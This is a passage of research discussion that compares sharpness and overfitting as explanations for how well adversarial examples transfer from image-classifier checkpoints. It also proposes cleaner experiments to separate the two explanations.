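Late in training, a network usually becomes both sharper and more closely fitted to its training images, so the sharpness and overfitting explanations make the same predictions about most checkpoints. Their predictions can differ just after a cut in the learning rate, when sharpness drops but training accuracy often jumps by more than validation accuracy, widening the gap between the two accuracies. Gubri and colleagues found the best single checkpoints at this point, which supports the sharpness explanation. The accuracy gap could still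 be a good way to choose a group of checkpoints, which is how Li and colleagues used it.

The weight-decay results are also some evidence that overfitting isn't the whole explanation, since stronger weight decay usually reduces overfitting but didn't improve transfer. The SAM networks' lower validation accuracy on ImageNet is less informative, because their training accuracy may have fallen further, narrowing the gap between the two. LGV's single checkpoints were flatter than the starting network but usually worse sources of transferable examples, which counts against the sharpness explanation.

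A cleaner test would train a network on each image only once, which would keep the accuracy gap close to zero. If transfer still peaked after a cut in the learning rate and then declined, overfitting to particular training images couldn't be the cause. If the decline disappeared even though the network still became sharper after the cut, sharpness would be the weaker explanation.

Researchers could also train networks with different SAM radii and different amounts of data, then compare networks with the same accuracy gap but different sharpness, and networks with the same sharpness but different accuracy gaps. They would need a measure of sharpness that is unaffected by rescaling the weights. They should also measure each source's gradient alignment with outside models. If sharpness and the accuracy gap no longer predicted transfer among sources with the same alignment along the attack's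 path, they would matter only as indirect signs of that alignment.
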